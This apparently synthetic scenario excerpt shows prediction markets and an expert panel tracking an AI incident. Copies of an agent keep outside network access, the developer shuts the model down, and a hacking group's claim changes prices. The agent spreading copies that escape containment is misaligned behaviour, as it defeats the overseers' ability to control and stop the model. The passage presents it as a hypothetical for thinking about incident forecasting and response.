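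By hour 17 the engineers have found copies of the agent that still have access to outside networks. The conditional contracts price major damage at 0.32 with a shutdown and 0.14 without one, but officials ignore the difference because traders expect shutdowns mainly in bad cases. The panel now gives a Level 2 incident a 45% chance, and the developer agrees to shut the model down. Several trading programs stop at once because they run on the same model under other companies' names. Their owners had broken the rules by not registering them. The display marks the price as three hours old, and officials rely on the panel until trading resumes.

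The hacking group's statement at hour 36 lowers the price even though the number of victims hasn't changed, because a deliberate attack would not count. Responders keep disconnecting the agent's copies, since the work is the same whoever started the incident. The examiners later find no sign of outside commands in the logs. Traders still see a 12% chance that further evidence will reverse the final ruling.

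In this story the price passes the 10% threshold 13 hours before the developer's statement, because two suppliers noticed the break-ins and posted about them. If they had not noticed, the price would probably have stayed at 0.01 until hour 22, and officials would have had only the engineer's report.
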